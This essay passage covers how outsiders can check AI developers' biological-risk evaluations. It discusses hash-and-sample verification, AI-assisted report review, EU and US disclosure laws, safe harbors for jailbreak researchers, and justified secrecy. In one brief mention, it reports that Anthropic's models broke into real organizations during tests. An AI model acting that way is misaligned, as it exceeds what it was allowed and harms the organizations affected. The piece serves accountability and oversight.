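
An evaluator embedded in a company can look beyond the documents the company prepares for outsiders. METR (2026) described an exercise in which Anthropic received the full 26-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, but only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. The evaluator's colleagues therefore had less evidence for catching any mistakes.

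With this kind of access, an embedded evaluator could have followed a contractor's request through Anthropic's systems and asked why no biological filter examined it. The evaluator might still have missed the problem, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of flagged exchanges. Embedding an evaluator also does not change the export rules.

### What a barred reviewer can still check

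Suppose a developer has 200 transcripts about modifying a listed bacterium, and a British reviewer is not allowed to read them because the ITAR might apply. The reviewer can still control much of the procedure.

Before the test, the developer gives the outside reviewer a hash of the question file, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits the file. After the test, an authorized person computes the hash again in front of a witness the reviewer trusts. If the two hashes match, the developer has not replaced a difficult question after seeing the scores.

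She then picks 40 transcript numbers at random, and two US specialists regrade those transcripts without seeing the original grades. If 13 or more of the 200 original grades were wrong, a random sample of 40 would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing them all. Full agreement is therefore good evidence that the developer made at most about a dozen grading errors, provided the new graders are reliable. She can test the graders by mixing in a few harmless answers with mistakes she already knows about.

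She could not learn from this procedure whether the questions measured the right ability or whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous answers. She would have to rely on the two specialists for that, so she should choose them herself or ask a government body to do it. Even their written opinion would need an export-control check before she received it. Secure rooms and enclaves can protect the transcripts from theft during this work, but she would still need permission to read them.

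An AI model could also read the transcripts and return only a verdict. Anthropic tried something similar with its August 2026 Risk Report. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it to look for omissions or excessive redactions. In 24 minutes the model produced a review with three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. This kind of review can catch errors quickly, but it isn't very independent, because Anthropic made the reviewer and chose what to ask it. A model from another developer would be more independent, but the company under review would have to be willing to show it the files and able to keep them on computers in the United States.

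No developer appears to have published a chemical or biological test that outsiders checked in these ways.

### What laws on external review require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer may skip the outside test only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. If it found no evaluator, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

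Under the code, the public may get only a summary of the developer's report on a model. The EU's AI Office gets the full report, except for redactions that national security laws require. A US developer could plausibly use this exception to redact a passage subject to ITAR export controls. The code therefore allows for cases where even the regulator cannot read the whole report, but it does not provide for anyone else to check the missing passage.

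California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, though it does not require them to use any. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a developer had redacted honestly, but an outside evaluator gets no right to see the text in the meantime.

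New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach to publication and redaction. Illinois SB 315 puts more weight on audits. An outsider conducting a required audit has a stronger reason to ask for restricted files, but a state cannot issue a federal export license or a security clearance.

An audit firm could assign US persons to export-controlled files or apply for authorization before the audit starts. If it can do neither, it should state in its report exactly what it could not examine. Financial auditors do this when a client's records are missing, and investors know to treat the resulting opinion with more caution.

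Developers already build some of these duties into their procedures. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the EU code and SB 53, and it uses outside evaluators' findings in its decisions about releasing models. It still ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself.

### Safe harbors for independent researchers

Everyone discussed so far works with the developer's cooperation. Independent researchers often test public models without asking, which the company's terms of service may forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence came mainly from their own experience and conversations with colleagues, so it shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were. It also leaves out researchers whom the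 rules deterred from starting.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. The first is not to sue those who act in good faith, follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only one to decide what counts as good faith. The second is to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or nonprofits could decide who gets this protected access, so that companies could not pick only friendly reviewers.

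Over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, although some had moved toward it. OpenAI had extended its promise to some academic safety research, and Anthropic had begun paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across high-risk subjects, including CBRN.

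In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI testing. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to relax some of their terms of service, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also agree to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over the authorized work. The promise covers only systems the organization owns or controls, so a company that builds its product on another developer's model may be unable to authorize tests of that model.

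A company can promise not to sue, but the government decides whether to prosecute crimes or impose export penalties. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would cover civil but not criminal liability, and Klyman and colleagues exclude research that is already illegal.

The company's consent can still matter for some crimes. The main US hacking law punishes access to a computer "without authorization", so permission from the owner may mean that no offense took place. CSAM and export offenses do not depend on whether the owner gave permission. Even if a developer authorizes someone to jailbreak its image model, that person commits a crime by using the jailbreak to make CSAM. Protection for such a test would have to come from the government, as in the proposals for a criminal-law safe harbor.

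For export controls, a broad safe harbor could increase the developer's risk. Suppose the developer invites researchers worldwide to look for biological jailbreaks, and one in Singapore gets the model to produce controlled instructions. The developer has promised not to sue her, but it may have exported the instructions to her without a license. The export would also be harder to call a surprise, because the developer asked people to try to get such instructions from the model. A safer program would limit the most sensitive subjects to researchers whom the developer has screened for export purposes, and let others show that a safeguard fails on a harmless substitute.

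### How much secrecy is justified?

The best argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. A full transcript with an expert's corrections could help an attacker for years, and most readers would lack the expertise to check it. Sharing it with a small group is also risky. In a footnote to its August report, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 one of its contractors could probably have hired a threat actor, for example as a red teamer. A few contractors also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which ran without biological filters for about two weeks of that period.

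The best argument for accountability is that the developer decides what to hide and benefits if readers believe its conclusion. Anthropic left one incident out of the August report entirely, although the review by Mythos 5 rated it among the most informative about the model's behavior and suggested publishing a less detailed account. Outsiders cannot judge whether withholding it was right. After Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered questions about the models' instructions and recorded reasoning.

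Giving a respected expert early access to a report does little to verify its results. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks read Anthropic's September report on misuse before its release and called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His reaction shows that a specialist takes the findings seriously, but checking them would require examining the conversations behind the report.

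There is a convincing case for keeping hazardous instructions secret, but a much weaker one for the rest of a safety report. Commercial sensitivity may justify keeping text from competitors, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Developers could label each redaction as hazardous, legally restricted or commercial, so that readers could see how much was removed for each reason. For questions as important as whether a model can help make a biological weapon, at least one reviewer the developer did not choose should be able to read the hazardous part. Any export authorization needed should be arranged before testing begins.
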